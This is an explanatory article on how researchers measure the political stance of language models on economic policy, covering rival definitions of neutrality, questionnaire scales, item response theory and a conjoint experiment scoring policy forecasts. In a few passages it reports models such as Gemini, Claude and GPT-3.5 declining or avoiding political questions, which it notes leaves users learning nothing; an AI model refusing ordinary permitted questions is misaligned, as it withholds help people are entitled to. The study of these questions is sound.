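# Political neutrality of language models: measuring their stance on economic policy, and what asking for reasons adds

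## What it means for a language model to be neutral on economic policy

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a large body of text, to continue the text a person gives it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. A politically neutral model's answers would not favor any political side. For several years, researchers, journalists and vendors (the companies that develop the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) have tried to measure how close existing models come to neutrality. Many of their questions concern economic policy, such as taxes, wages, trade and regulation. The results often conflict. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), Grok leans left in some evaluations, like most models, but in another it was the only one of eight models to lean right. The results differ partly because people mean different things by "neutral."

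Neutrality matters because people ask language models about politics. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 21% of US adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November 2026 midterm elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that voters treat chatbots as nonpartisan researchers and use them in place of voter guides and news coverage. Readers have less reason to discount a source that seems nonpartisan than a party's leaflet. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, cite experiments in which talking to a model changed people's political attitudes, even when nobody intended to persuade them. The White House has demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors since July 2025, and vendors have written their own definitions of neutrality.

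### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software draws one according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If asked about the minimum wage, a model might give a 50% probability to an opening that leads to "yes, gradually" and 30% to one that leads to "economists disagree." Two users who type the same words can therefore get different replies from the same model.

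The probabilities come from training. A model first learns to predict text. In post-training, the vendor trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers, which shapes whether it takes a side on wages, lays out both cases or declines to answer. A vendor can change this behavior from one version to the next. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recounts how Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, disliked one of the model's answers in July 2025 and released a new version the next day. The New York Times compared that summer's version with the one from May and found that more than half the answers to a set of political questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy.

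Most products also add text that users never see, such as the vendor's system instructions before every conversation and, in some products, notes from the user's earlier chats. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 US users asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same political questions, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's own party. The shift was small (a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread) and the analysis is preliminary, but a researcher who queries the model through a programming interface, with no user history, would miss it. The language of the questions can also matter. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study built on Swiss referendums, found that switching between national languages barely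 affected GPT-5.4 and Claude but changed the politics of the answers from Mistral and Llama.

### Stance, lean and the economic axis

A stance is the position expressed in an answer to a policy question, whatever its cause. For example, a model that answers "agree" to the proposition "the minimum wage should be raised" has expressed a stance, whether the cause was training, a hidden instruction, the user's wording or chance.

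Researchers usually place economic stances on a line from market-oriented, which favors markets and limited government, to intervention-oriented, which favors government action to correct markets and reduce inequality. Here, "agree" counts as an intervention-oriented stance. The line is a simplification, since some of people's views don't fall along it. When Stray and colleagues collected the positions of 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, they found that opinions about labor unions were nearly unrelated to the general liberal–conservative divide.

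A model has a lean if its stances tend to fall on one side across many questions and wordings, so one answer cannot establish a lean. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that, because of sampling, a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a biased answer. By the same logic, a model with a marked lean will sometimes give a balanced one.

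The proposition also doesn't specify the new minimum wage. The US federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Tying the minimum wage to inflation is favored by nearly two-thirds*, and many states set a higher one. "Raised" could mean raised to $9, which would change nothing in states that already require more, or to $25.

### Rival meanings of "neutral"

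The simplest measure of neutrality is the midpoint of a scale. Many tests use a Likert scale, an ordered set of answers, usually five, that runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." The neutral answer is then "neither agree nor disagree," and a neutral model is one whose scores average out to the middle. This measure is easy to compute but hard to justify. Fisher and colleagues argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had models role-play a decision on a $25 minimum wage, and most argued both sides before settling on a compromise. GPT-5.4, for example, endorsed the living wage principle, though "not in a way that ignores the shop owner." Such a compromise is still a political position, because it sets a wage that someone has to pay. The middle also depends on the question. A model that consistently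 supports a $15 minimum wage could agree that the minimum wage should be raised but disagree that it should be raised to $25.

Another possible standard for neutrality is the position of the median voter, the person in the middle if all voters lined up by the policy they prefer. Morning Consult found that three in four US adults support a $15 federal minimum wage. By this standard, "agree" is the neutral answer, and "neither agree nor disagree" is more market-oriented than the typical public view. But the neutral answer depends on the proposed wage and on which group's median is used. The Program for Public Consultation found that two-thirds of voters favored $15 but fewer than half of Republicans did, while $12 had majority support in both parties. A majority can also be mistaken about what a policy will do.

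That worry leads some people to define neutrality by expert opinion. A neutral model would then lean the same way as economists, with about the same confidence. Asked about a $15 minimum wage, it would often answer "uncertain". Chicago Booth reported that nearly 40% of a panel of leading economists were unsure about its effect on employment. This standard works best for claims about effects, because economists have no special authority over how much inequality a country should accept.

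Equal treatment of both sides can mean several things. Even-handedness means giving opposing political requests equally helpful, detailed and respectful answers. If one user asks for an essay in favor of a higher minimum wage and another for an essay against it, both should get a good essay. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) counts fulfilling such a request as neutral and refusing it as a failure of neutrality. For a question with "should" in it, the same standard calls for a balanced answer that does not steer the user. How balanced the answer must be is also disputed. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* uses a definition modeled on Wikipedia's own policy, which requires significant viewpoints to appear in proportion, and this need not mean equal space.

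Stray and colleagues define equal treatment by how much each side approves of an answer. Let *s*₁ be the average approval, from 0 to 1, among people who support a $15 minimum wage, and *s*₂ the average among people who oppose it. They first discard any answer if another scores higher with one group and at least as high with the other. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Without the first step, an answer that both sides dislike equally could count as neutral. Across the 20 issues, Grok's default answers scored 0.61 with the liberal side and 0.60 with the conservative side. Answers that gave each side one short paragraph were just as even and scored higher, at 0.69 and 0.68. Stray and colleagues concede that approval is not the same as truth, since an answer could in principle please everyone by omitting an unwelcome estimate of job losses. They expect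 partisans to catch such omissions, but leave testing this to future work.

Finally, a model can decline to take a side. When Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025, Gemini kept refusing to answer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused, while most of the others answered after being pressed once or twice. Fisher and colleagues object that taking no position favors whichever side is already stronger. The federal minimum wage, for example, is a fixed dollar amount, so leaving it alone lets inflation lower its real value. The objection seems weaker for a chatbot than for a legislature, since a chatbot's silence does not keep any law in place. A more obvious problem with refusing is that the user learns nothing. A model can soften a refusal with a related fact, such as that the federal minimum has not changed since 2009, but Fisher and colleagues warn that a bare fact can read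 as an endorsement. Users could easily take this one as a hint that a raise is overdue.

Suppose a model answers "agree, since moderate increases eliminate few jobs." This answer is biased toward intervention if measured from the midpoint, but neutral if measured against the median voter. An economist might accept it for a $9 minimum wage but call it overconfident for $15. Anyone who wants the model to present both sides, or to give no verdict, would object at any amount. If the model instead gives each side a paragraph and no verdict, it treats both sides equally and takes neither. But for a $15 minimum wage, it has then given half its space to a view that perhaps a third of voters hold, so a critic who measures from public opinion can call it biased toward the market.

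*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the political philosopher John Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect cannot all hold at once, and that neutrality of effect is impossible in any case. A model may present both sides of the minimum wage debate with perfect care and still move more readers one way than the other. Stray and colleagues observe that to prevent this, the model would have to hide the facts most likely to change a reader's mind. Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's more modest idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose ways to approximate neutrality.

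### The value part and the factual part

Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on how the increase would affect employment, hours, prices and incomes. It also depends on how much inequality matters, and on how to weigh higher pay for many workers against lost jobs for a few. Economists call claims about effects positive and claims about values normative.

After California required large fast-food chains to pay $20 an hour, one study estimated that fast-food employment fell by 2.7% relative to the rest of the country, or about 18,000 jobs. Two people can accept that estimate and still disagree about the law because one of them cares more about the workers who kept their jobs at higher pay. Richard McKenzie, who cites the figures for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that supporters of such laws quote the percentage and opponents quote the number of jobs. Both figures are correct,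 but a model that reports only one of them helps the side that quotes it.

The economists' panel answered both parts separately when the proposal was $9 an hour. In results published by the Kent A. Clark Center, the panel split almost evenly on whether the increase would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find a job, with 34% agreeing and 32% disagreeing. On whether the costs were small enough, compared with the benefits, to make the increase desirable, 47% agreed and 11% disagreed. So some of the economists who expected harm, or were unsure about it, must not have opposed the policy. Austan Goolsbee commented on the second statement, "Depends what your social welfare function looks like." A social welfare function is a person's rule for adding up gains and losses to different people.

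In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, Milton Friedman (1966) thought that most of the public dispute over economic policy was about facts, since every policy conclusion rests on a prediction. His main example was the minimum wage. Both camps wanted a living wage for all, but they disagreed about whether a legal minimum would reduce poverty or increase it. Better evidence should therefore bring them closer to agreement. McKenzie, who shares Friedman's opposition to minimum wages, concedes that hundreds of studies since then have not done so.

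*Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1998) surveyed specialists at 40 leading research universities and found that their policy positions tracked their values more closely than their numerical estimates of economic effects. This is evidence against Friedman's claim but does not quite refute it, because he was writing about citizens at large. Specialists read the same studies, so differences in values may be more visible among them. But people do not always share the goal that Friedman took for granted. Econlib describes a Progressive Era dispute, in the early twentieth century, in which both sides expected a minimum wage to destroy jobs but disagreed over whether that was good.

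Economic policy mixes factual questions and value judgments more thoroughly than most political subjects do. Much of the abortion debate would remain even if everyone agreed on the medical facts. A minimum wage, by contrast, is mostly a means to other ends, so almost any argument for or against it includes a forecast of its effects. These forecasts are hard to check because economists can seldom run the experiments they want and have to rely on whatever changes governments happen to make. Friedman also thought that laymen and experts alike are tempted to adjust their factual conclusions to fit the policies they already prefer.

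Even a factual question can contain a value judgment. David Cutler, another member of the panel, reasonably hesitated over the word "noticeably" in the $9 statement. How many lost jobs count as noticeable depends partly on how much one minds losing them. Opinion polls have the same difficulty. When the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters which mattered more, a higher minimum wage for some workers or more entry-level jobs, 44% chose the wage and 43% the jobs. Once the question set higher wages against jobs, there was no majority like the large one for $15.

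So a language model's "agree" is ambiguous even when the model gives that answer every time. It may reflect an estimate that few people would lose their jobs, or a judgment that higher pay is worth many lost jobs. Evidence could correct the estimate but not the judgment.

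## Choosing the questions and building a scale

Since one answer cannot establish a political lean, researchers ask a model about many economic statements and combine its answers into a score. They choose the statements and decide which side each answer favors and how much it counts. These choices affect the score even if the model's answers stay the same.

### From four statements to a score

Suppose a researcher picks four statements and offers five answers to each, from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2). Positive scores will mean market-oriented, so the researcher has to flip the sign for the statements where agreeing favors intervention.

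| Statement | Model's answer | Agreeing favors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should raise the minimum wage | Agree (+1) | Intervention | −1 |
| The government should cut taxes on company profits | Disagree (−1) | Markets | −1 |
| The government should limit rent increases | Strongly agree (+2) | Intervention | −2 |
| The government should abolish tariffs | Agree (+1) | Markets | +1 |

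The average is −0.75, on the intervention-oriented side. Without the flips, the same answers would average +0.75, which looks market-oriented but mostly reflects how often the model agreed.

The coding is not always obvious. Abolishing tariffs is market-oriented in principle, but US Republicans under Donald Trump have favored tariffs. A researcher who codes statements by party would therefore also reverse the score for the tariff statement, and the average would fall to −1.25.

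A confidence interval shows how far the average might move with other statements of the same kind. One common method, the bootstrap, draws four scores at random from the four in the table, allowing repeats, and averages them. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the averages run from −1.75 to +0.5. This range includes zero, so the four answers don't establish a lean. More statements would narrow the range, but asking the same four a thousand times would only remove the randomness in how the model answers them. A narrow interval can still be misleading if the list is lopsided, for example if the researcher left out every topic on which the model favors markets.

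### The economic axis of the Political Compass Test

Many studies take their questions from the Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001. According to *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), the quiz has 62 propositions, 14 of them under the heading of the economy, and offers four possible answers, none of them neutral. It gives one score from economic left to right and another from socially libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and +10. Eighteen propositions about markets, redistribution and the role of the state count toward the economic score, so at least four of them must come from other parts of the quiz.

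The propositions do not count equally. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), each answer has a weight on each axis. The study averages each proposition's contribution over four runs, adds up the averages and rescales the total. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructed the weights and found that switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic proposition moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same switch on a social proposition moves the social score by 0.47. A few answers can therefore shift the economic score noticeably. If a model answered at random, its economic score would typically differ from its long-run average by about two points, and its social score by slightly more than one.

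*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at −8.38 on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, close to the left end. It is hard to know how extreme that is. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out that there is little documentation of how the test's makers developed the propositions or on whom they tested them. They also object that some propositions are irrelevant, such as one about astrology, and that others use loaded wording that steers the answer. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) adds an objection specific to language models, that their answers change with the answer format and with slight rewording.

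*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the test anyway, because a fixed format makes it practical to compare millions of answers. This justification is strongest for comparisons made under identical conditions. When *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* trained GPT-4.1 further on left-coded material, its score moved left from −8.38, while right-coded material removed or reversed its left lean. The direction of such a change is useful evidence even if the starting score is uninformative.

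### Items with a theory behind them

Faulborn and colleagues started from political scientists' usual definition of an ideology as a set of ideas that fit together and stay stable. By this definition, a model that argues for both sides has no ideology, and its score should be near zero. Because two dimensions describe US public opinion better than one, they scored economic and cultural statements separately. They took statements from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which researchers have used for decades to study attitudes, and added the Political Compass propositions for comparison, bringing the total to 89 statements.

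Two of the researchers labeled each statement as left or right and as economic or cultural. Their agreement on left or right had a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is respectable, but even informed readers sometimes disagreed about which side a statement favors.

GPT-4 then wrote a paraphrase and a politically opposite version of each statement. Each of the three versions was asked in ten ways, giving 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered every prompt three times, giving 88,110 responses. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and nine open models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families, all now several generations old. Four were base models, which have had no post-training. Most prompts let the model answer freely, and a classifier sorted the answers into "agree," "disagree," "neutral" and "unrelated." Faulborn and colleagues discarded about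 a third of the data because the classifier's confidence was too low.

To compute a score, they took all the answers to left-wing statements and counted those that agreed (*A*), disagreed (*D*) or were neutral (*N*):

Bias_left = (*A* − *D*) / (*A* + *D* + *N*)

They did the same for right-wing statements, and combined the two:

Total bias = (Bias_right − Bias_left) / 2

The total runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%. It agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%. Its bias is 0.4 on the left-wing statements and −0.2 on the right-wing ones, so its total is −0.3. A model that agreed with everything would score 0, so acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement, does not register as a political lean.

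No model scored clearly on the right. In all three open families, the base models scored around zero and the post-trained versions leaned left. However, the base models gave so many unusable answers that their scores are very uncertain. GPT-4 was close to the center and GPT-3.5 well to the left. The most left-leaning models were only about halfway to the extreme. Among post-trained models, the economic and cultural scores hardly differed, so social issues alone do not explain the lean.

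Some models' measured positions also depended on the source of the statements. GPT-3.5 scored further left on the Political Compass propositions than on the survey statements, and three other models also showed a significant gap between the two sources. Faulborn and colleagues compared the model rankings from the two sources using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Tau was 0.71 for economic statements and 0.60 for cultural ones. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so the order differed for roughly 8 pairs on economics and 11 on culture.

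Faulborn and colleagues conclude that the Political Compass Test exaggerates the bias of some models, but they do not think this discredits earlier research that used it. Their conclusion holds only if the survey gives the correct score. The survey is better documented than the test, but its designers built it to measure people, not language models.

Faulborn and colleagues illustrate the problem with two statements about government assistance. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass proposition that people who can work but refuse to "should not expect society's support," a market-oriented stance. It also agreed with the survey statement "Government should take more responsibility to ensure that everyone is provided for," an intervention-oriented stance. They attribute the opposite results to framing.

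But these stances are compatible, because a person can want generous benefits for everyone except those who turn down work. The Political Compass proposition is about the conditions for aid, while the survey statement is about how far the government's responsibility extends. If a questionnaire included only one of them, the choice would determine which side of the axis GPT-3.5 landed on, even though its two answers don't contradict each other.

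### Weighting items by how much they reveal

A simple average treats every statement as equally informative. Item response theory, a statistical method common in psychological and educational testing, estimates how informative each one is. In its two-parameter version, the probability of a market-oriented answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the respondent's position on the economic axis, where higher values are more market-oriented. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the position at which the two answers are equally likely. Its discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the probability of each answer changes around that point.

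On an item with *b* = 0 and *a* = 2, a respondent at *θ* = +1 gives the market-oriented answer 88% of the time and one at *θ* = −1 gives it 12% of the time, so a single answer is strong evidence of which respondent gave it. If *a* = 0.3, the probabilities are 57% and 43%, and a single answer is very weak evidence. Difficulty also matters, because opposing a $9 minimum wage suggests a firmly market-oriented respondent, whereas many moderates would oppose $25. A simple average would count the two answers equally.

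Estimating these parameters requires many respondents with varied positions. Surveys have thousands of people, but there are far fewer language models, and many answer alike. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, got around this by making their own respondents. They trained liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. They then put 105 economic and social statements to these four models and the two originals, 105 times each.

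The analysis first modeled whether an answer took a position at all and then, for answers that did, which side it favored and how strongly. The original GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time and the original Llama 55.02%, compared with 0.42% to 12.56% for the politically trained versions. The item with the most weight in the avoidance score was economic: "The government should prioritize opportunities for economic growth over economic equality." When the original Llama did take positions, its score fell between those of its liberal and conservative versions.

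Wachter and colleagues conclude that standard models are much less ideological than earlier studies claimed. They and Faulborn and colleagues, who found a left lean in GPT-3.5, could both be right, because the two studies worded their questions differently. Wachter and colleagues asked how far the model agreed or disagreed, whereas several of Faulborn and colleagues' prompts asked directly for its opinion. A model might usually avoid one form of question and lean left when it answers the other. GPT-3.5's avoidance rate of 92.55% also leaves little to score, since the model took a position on only about eight of the 105 statements in each run.

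The item weights are also limited because they reflect which statements best separate these six models, four of which the researchers had trained to be partisan. Running each model 105 times does not add new points of view. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of baseline models strongly affects the outcome, and describe the work as a pilot.

### Averages that hide strong stances

A score near zero is ambiguous, however a researcher weights the items. On the four-statement scale above, a model that scored −2, −2, +2 and +2 would average zero, and so would one that answered "neither agree nor disagree" every time.

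Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, looked for such cancellation in 43 models, including several from 2026. They told each model to pretend to be a US voter and to support or oppose 46 policies from a survey of 60,000 Americans. For each topic, they scaled the scores so that the average strong Democrat got 0 and the average strong Republican got 1. Mistral Large scored −0.46 on immigration and −0.34 on abortion but 0.84 on policing. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored −0.21 on healthcare and 1.05 on gun control.

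The cancellation was only partial. About half of the topic scores were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3% were to the right of the average strong Republican. Across the whole survey, every model was on the Democratic side. A score below zero does not require radical views, because strong Democrats do not all choose the liberal answer every time, and a model that always does will score to the left of their average.

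On government spending, there was hardly any cancellation. The median voter scored 0.25, while 29 of the 39 models in the topic breakdown scored exactly −0.24, and none was to the right of the median voter. Results were more mixed on taxes, a topic Aldahoul and colleagues took from a 2024 edition of the survey. The median voter scored 0.08, as did many models, and others were well to the right.

Averaging scores across economic topics can mislead. Grok 3 and Grok 4 both scored 0.71 on taxes, fairly close to strong Republicans, and −0.41 on welfare and housing, to the left of strong Democrats. Their average over the two topics is 0.15, close to the median American voter's average of about 0.18, even though both models are far from the median voter on each topic.

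Aldahoul and colleagues also measured inconsistency, as the variance of the 46 answers when conservative answers are coded +1 and liberal answers −1. The models averaged 0.60, close to the 0.61 of strong partisans and below the median voter's 0.79. The researchers take this to mean that models are about as consistent as strong partisans. But when every answer is +1 or −1, the variance is 1 minus the square of the average. Any respondent who gives about 18% conservative answers therefore has a variance of 0.60, whichever topics those answers are on. The variance adds no information to the average, and only the topic scores can show whether conservative answers on some topics offset liberal answers on others.

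Random-looking answers can also produce a moderate average. When the same models voted on bills in Congress and on Supreme Court cases, they sided with each party about equally often. Aldahoul and colleagues note that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative, so the votes don't consistently favor either side. Such a model may look moderate only because it failed to identify which side was which.

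A test that allows neutral answers can distinguish a model that avoids taking sides from one that sometimes takes one side and sometimes the other. Aldahoul and colleagues collected political questions that people had asked ChatGPT and used three language models to label each reply as liberal, conservative or neutral. The original ChatGPT replies were liberal more often than conservative by about 6 percentage points, and Grok 4.1 Fast's by about 7. Despite these similar gaps, 81% of the ChatGPT replies were neutral, compared with 66% of Grok's, because Grok gave both liberal and conservative replies more often.

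### What a neutral option changes

Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025), in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, tested what happens when a neutral choice is available. They gave seven small open models 1,048 economic news headlines. For each headline, a model wrote one article as a socialist journalist, one as a capitalist journalist and one with no assigned perspective. The same model then picked the article it preferred from a shuffled set, without being told how each was written. In one condition it chose between the socialist and capitalist articles, and in another it could also choose the neutral one.

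| Model | Socialist vs. capitalist (%) | Socialist / capitalist / neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Command R | 45 vs. 55 | 26 / 34 / 40 |
| Qwen | 67 vs. 33 | 35 / 27 / 38 |
| Mistral | 49 vs. 51 | 41 / 32 / 27 |
| Phi-4 | 49 vs. 51 | 34 / 33 / 33 |
| GLM | 59 vs. 41 | 45 / 28 / 27 |
| Gemma | 54 vs. 46 | 31 / 29 / 40 |
| Llama | 47 vs. 52 | 27 / 39 / 33 |

When choosing between a socialist and a capitalist article, Qwen and GLM, both developed in China, clearly preferred the socialist one, and the other models were close to even. When a neutral article was added, Command R, Qwen and Gemma chose it most often. Mistral went from an almost even split to a clear preference for socialist over capitalist articles.

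Kennedy and colleagues ran the same experiment with Democratic, Republican and neutral articles on political topics. They report that the neutral option barely shifted party preferences but made the economic results more balanced. All seven models did prefer the Democratic article with or without the neutral option, but the proportions shifted. Llama favored Democratic over Republican articles by 54% to 46% when it had two options, and by 49% to 17%, or almost three to one, when it had three.

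Models also chose the neutral article no more often on economic topics (34% of the time on average) than on political topics (35%). Both figures are about what random choice among three articles would produce. The economic rankings probably changed more because most of the economic preferences were weak to begin with. When the other two articles are nearly tied, a neutral article chosen a third of the time can easily come first.

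The preferences may also have little to do with economics, since a model might pick an article because it is better written. The labels are also imperfect. When ten people read 500 of the economic articles, their judgment matched the intended perspective 75% of the time, from 63% for Gemma's articles to 87% for Phi-4's. When asked to identify the neutral article, the models agreed with the human readers in 68% to 85% of cases, about twice as often as they had chosen it as their favorite.

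## Scoring policies with no explanation allowed

A questionnaire usually names a policy and leaves the model to infer its effects. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) instead gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini an economic policy proposal with a forecast of its effects, and required it to reply with a one-integer score and no explanation. This is a forced choice, a format in which the model must pick one of the listed answers or give only a number. Nearly every reply is usable because the model cannot hedge or present both sides, but it also cannot give its reasons.

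### How a conjoint experiment works

A model's score for a stimulus package that creates jobs does not show how negatively the model rates unemployment, because the package would probably also raise government debt and perhaps prices, and the score would reflect all of these effects at once. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) describes the same problem in surveys of people. An earlier experiment on attitudes to immigration had changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together. Respondents could have inferred a different education or religion from any of these, so nobody could tell which difference had affected their answers.

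A conjoint experiment varies each feature separately. Marketing researchers introduced the method in the early 1970s to learn which features of a product matter to buyers. In one example from Hainmueller and colleagues, Americans saw pairs of imaginary immigrants who differed in nine ways, including education, profession and country of origin. They chose which of the two to admit and rated each from one to seven. Because the combinations were mostly random, immigrants from different countries had, on average, much the same education and jobs, so any difference in their ratings had to come from the country itself.

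Conjoint experiments usually report an average marginal component effect for each feature. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this as the average change in the probability of choosing a profile when one feature moves from a reference level to a target level, averaged over all the other features. If respondents rate profiles instead of choosing between them, the effect is the average change in the rating.

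Hainmueller and colleagues designed their estimates to hold whether people weigh every feature carefully or rely on a shortcut. Because the method does not depend on any theory of how respondents decide, it is easy to apply to a language model, whose decision process is obscure. For the same reason, the estimates describe the model's answers and not the process behind them.

### 64,000 scores from GPT-4o mini

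The first version of Chupilkin's paper, from July 2025, covered five policies. One was fiscal stimulus, meaning extra government spending or tax cuts to boost the economy. Each forecast listed seven outcomes: economic growth, unemployment, inflation, government debt, inequality, financial stability and environmental harm. Each outcome had two possible levels, which makes 2⁷ = 128 forecasts per policy. GPT-4o mini, a small model now several generations old, scored each forecast 100 times, producing 5 × 128 × 100 = 64,000 answers.

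A linear regression then recovers the weight of each outcome:

Score = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*₇*x*₇ + *ε*

Here *x*₁ is 1 if the forecast contains the higher of the two unemployment figures and 0 if it contains the lower, and the other *x*'s do the same for the other outcomes. The weight *β*₁ is the number of points that higher unemployment adds to the score, and *ε* is the part of the score that the other terms don't account for. Since every combination of outcomes appears equally often, the estimate of *β*₁ is the average score of the 64 forecasts with higher unemployment minus the average score of the 64 with lower unemployment. Growth, inflation and the other outcomes are the same on average in both groups, so their effects cancel out.

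Over all five policies together, the effects were roughly as follows:

| Change in the forecast | Effect on the score (points) |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −16 |
| More environmental harm | −14 |
| More inequality | −14 |
| More government debt | −9 |
| Higher inflation | −7 |
| Higher growth | +3 |

Financial stability was also among the stronger influences. The weights can be added together, so the table shows trade-offs. More debt and higher inflation together lower a policy's score as much as higher unemployment alone. A policy that raised both growth and inequality would lose 11 points.

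Chupilkin concluded that the model was most sensitive to unemployment, inequality, financial stability and environmental harm, and less sensitive to growth, inflation and debt, the traditional concerns of macroeconomics. The pattern was similar for all five policies. It also appeared when models from other vendors scored the fiscal stimulus forecasts, though this agreement could have several causes.

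This design improves on a list of statements because the prompt forecasts each policy's effects. If a model simply agrees with a higher minimum wage, its answer doesn't show what effects it expects. With the forecast supplied, the score should mostly reflect how heavily the model weighs each effect. This works only to the extent that the model accepts the forecast. If a prompt predicts that a large stimulus will leave debt low, the model's answer might still reflect the usual association between stimulus and high debt.

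Forecasts are also less likely to prompt a refusal. GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position on over 90% of the political statements that Wachter and colleagues gave it. Asking a model to rate a policy forecast to lead to 5% unemployment does not sound like asking for a political opinion, even though the ratings reveal priorities. Hainmueller and colleagues note that people, too, may worry less about giving a socially unacceptable answer when a profile contains several possible reasons for any rating.

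The estimates are also very precise. Each weight comes from comparing 32,000 answers with another 32,000. Even if scores typically missed the formula's prediction by 20 points, chance would move a weight by only about 0.16 points. But the 64,000 answers come from only 640 different combinations of policy and forecast, so the weights could still change if the same outcomes were described differently.

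Wording could matter a good deal. "Harm" is negative in almost any text and "growth" is positive, so a model that learned from text might react to the word as well as to the quantity. Hainmueller and colleagues tested for this kind of effect in an experiment on presidential candidates, describing some as "White" and others as "Caucasian" to see whether the term itself changed people's answers. A researcher could likewise describe the same environmental forecast as "more harm" in half the prompts and as a rise in tons of emissions in the other half.

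### The size of the step

A weight measures the effect of moving between two particular levels, not the effect of growth or inequality in general. In the July experiment, the +3 for growth is the effect of a 1.5-percentage-point difference between the two growth forecasts. The −14 for inequality is the effect of a 2-point difference between the two forecasts on the Gini index, which runs from 0 if everyone has the same income to 100 if one person has all of it.

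Dividing each effect by its step gives about 2 points of score per percentage point of growth and 7 points per Gini point. If the experiment had used steps of 3 percentage points for growth and half a point for the Gini index, and the model responds in proportion, the effects would have been +6 for growth and −3.5 for inequality. Growth would then have outranked inequality, even though the model was the same.

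Health researchers, who use similar experiments to study what patients want, have long known about this. *Patients' preferences for primary health care*, a review of such experiments, notes that offering appointment waiting times of zero, one and two days would probably produce different results from offering one, three and five days. Levels that are very close together can make a feature look unimportant. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial, points out that people choosing between apps care little whether the rating is 4.8 or 4.7 stars but do notice a rating of 4. It also cites evidence that a feature with more levels than the others tends to look more important. Chupilkin avoided that distortion by giving every outcome two levels.

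A common remedy is to express each feature's largest effect as a share of the total, as *Attribute Preferences for Somatostatin Analogues in Neuroendocrine Tumours (NETs)* does for features of a cancer treatment. This puts all the effects on one scale, but the shares still depend on the steps, because a wider range produces a larger share.

The ratio of the two effects is more informative. At 7 points of score per Gini point and 2 per percentage point of growth, one extra Gini point is offset by 3.5 percentage points of extra growth. If the model's scores change in proportion to both quantities, this figure stays the same whichever steps the researcher picks, and readers can judge whether it is reasonable. Most people would probably think it is too much growth to require. Their answer should depend on how long the growth lasts, since an extra 1.5 percentage points for one year leaves incomes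 about 1.5% higher, while the same increase every year for a decade leaves them about 16% higher.

The growth weight is also low because the experiment changes growth while holding unemployment, debt and the other outcomes fixed. In a real economy, faster growth usually brings jobs and tax revenue, which are a large part of why people want it. Here, the weight measures only the value of extra output apart from its effects on the other outcomes. A respondent who cared about growth mainly because it creates jobs would give it a low weight in this experiment, even though they would rate it highly in conversation.

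Some of the 128 forecasts must also be unrealistic, such as those that pair the higher growth figure with the higher unemployment figure. Hainmueller and colleagues excluded combinations that were too unrealistic for people to judge meaningfully. For example, the imaginary doctors in their study always had at least two years of college. Using every combination keeps the arithmetic simple, but the resulting weights are averages that include some economies that seldom exist.

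### Growth in the revised version

In December 2025, Chupilkin posted a revised version with a new subtitle, a new abstract and a different finding about growth.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest influences | Unemployment, inequality, financial stability, environmental harm | Growth, unemployment, inequality |
| Weaker influences | Growth, inflation, government debt | Inflation, government debt |
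| Consistency | Across policy scenarios and across models | Across models, with some sensitivity to the scenario |

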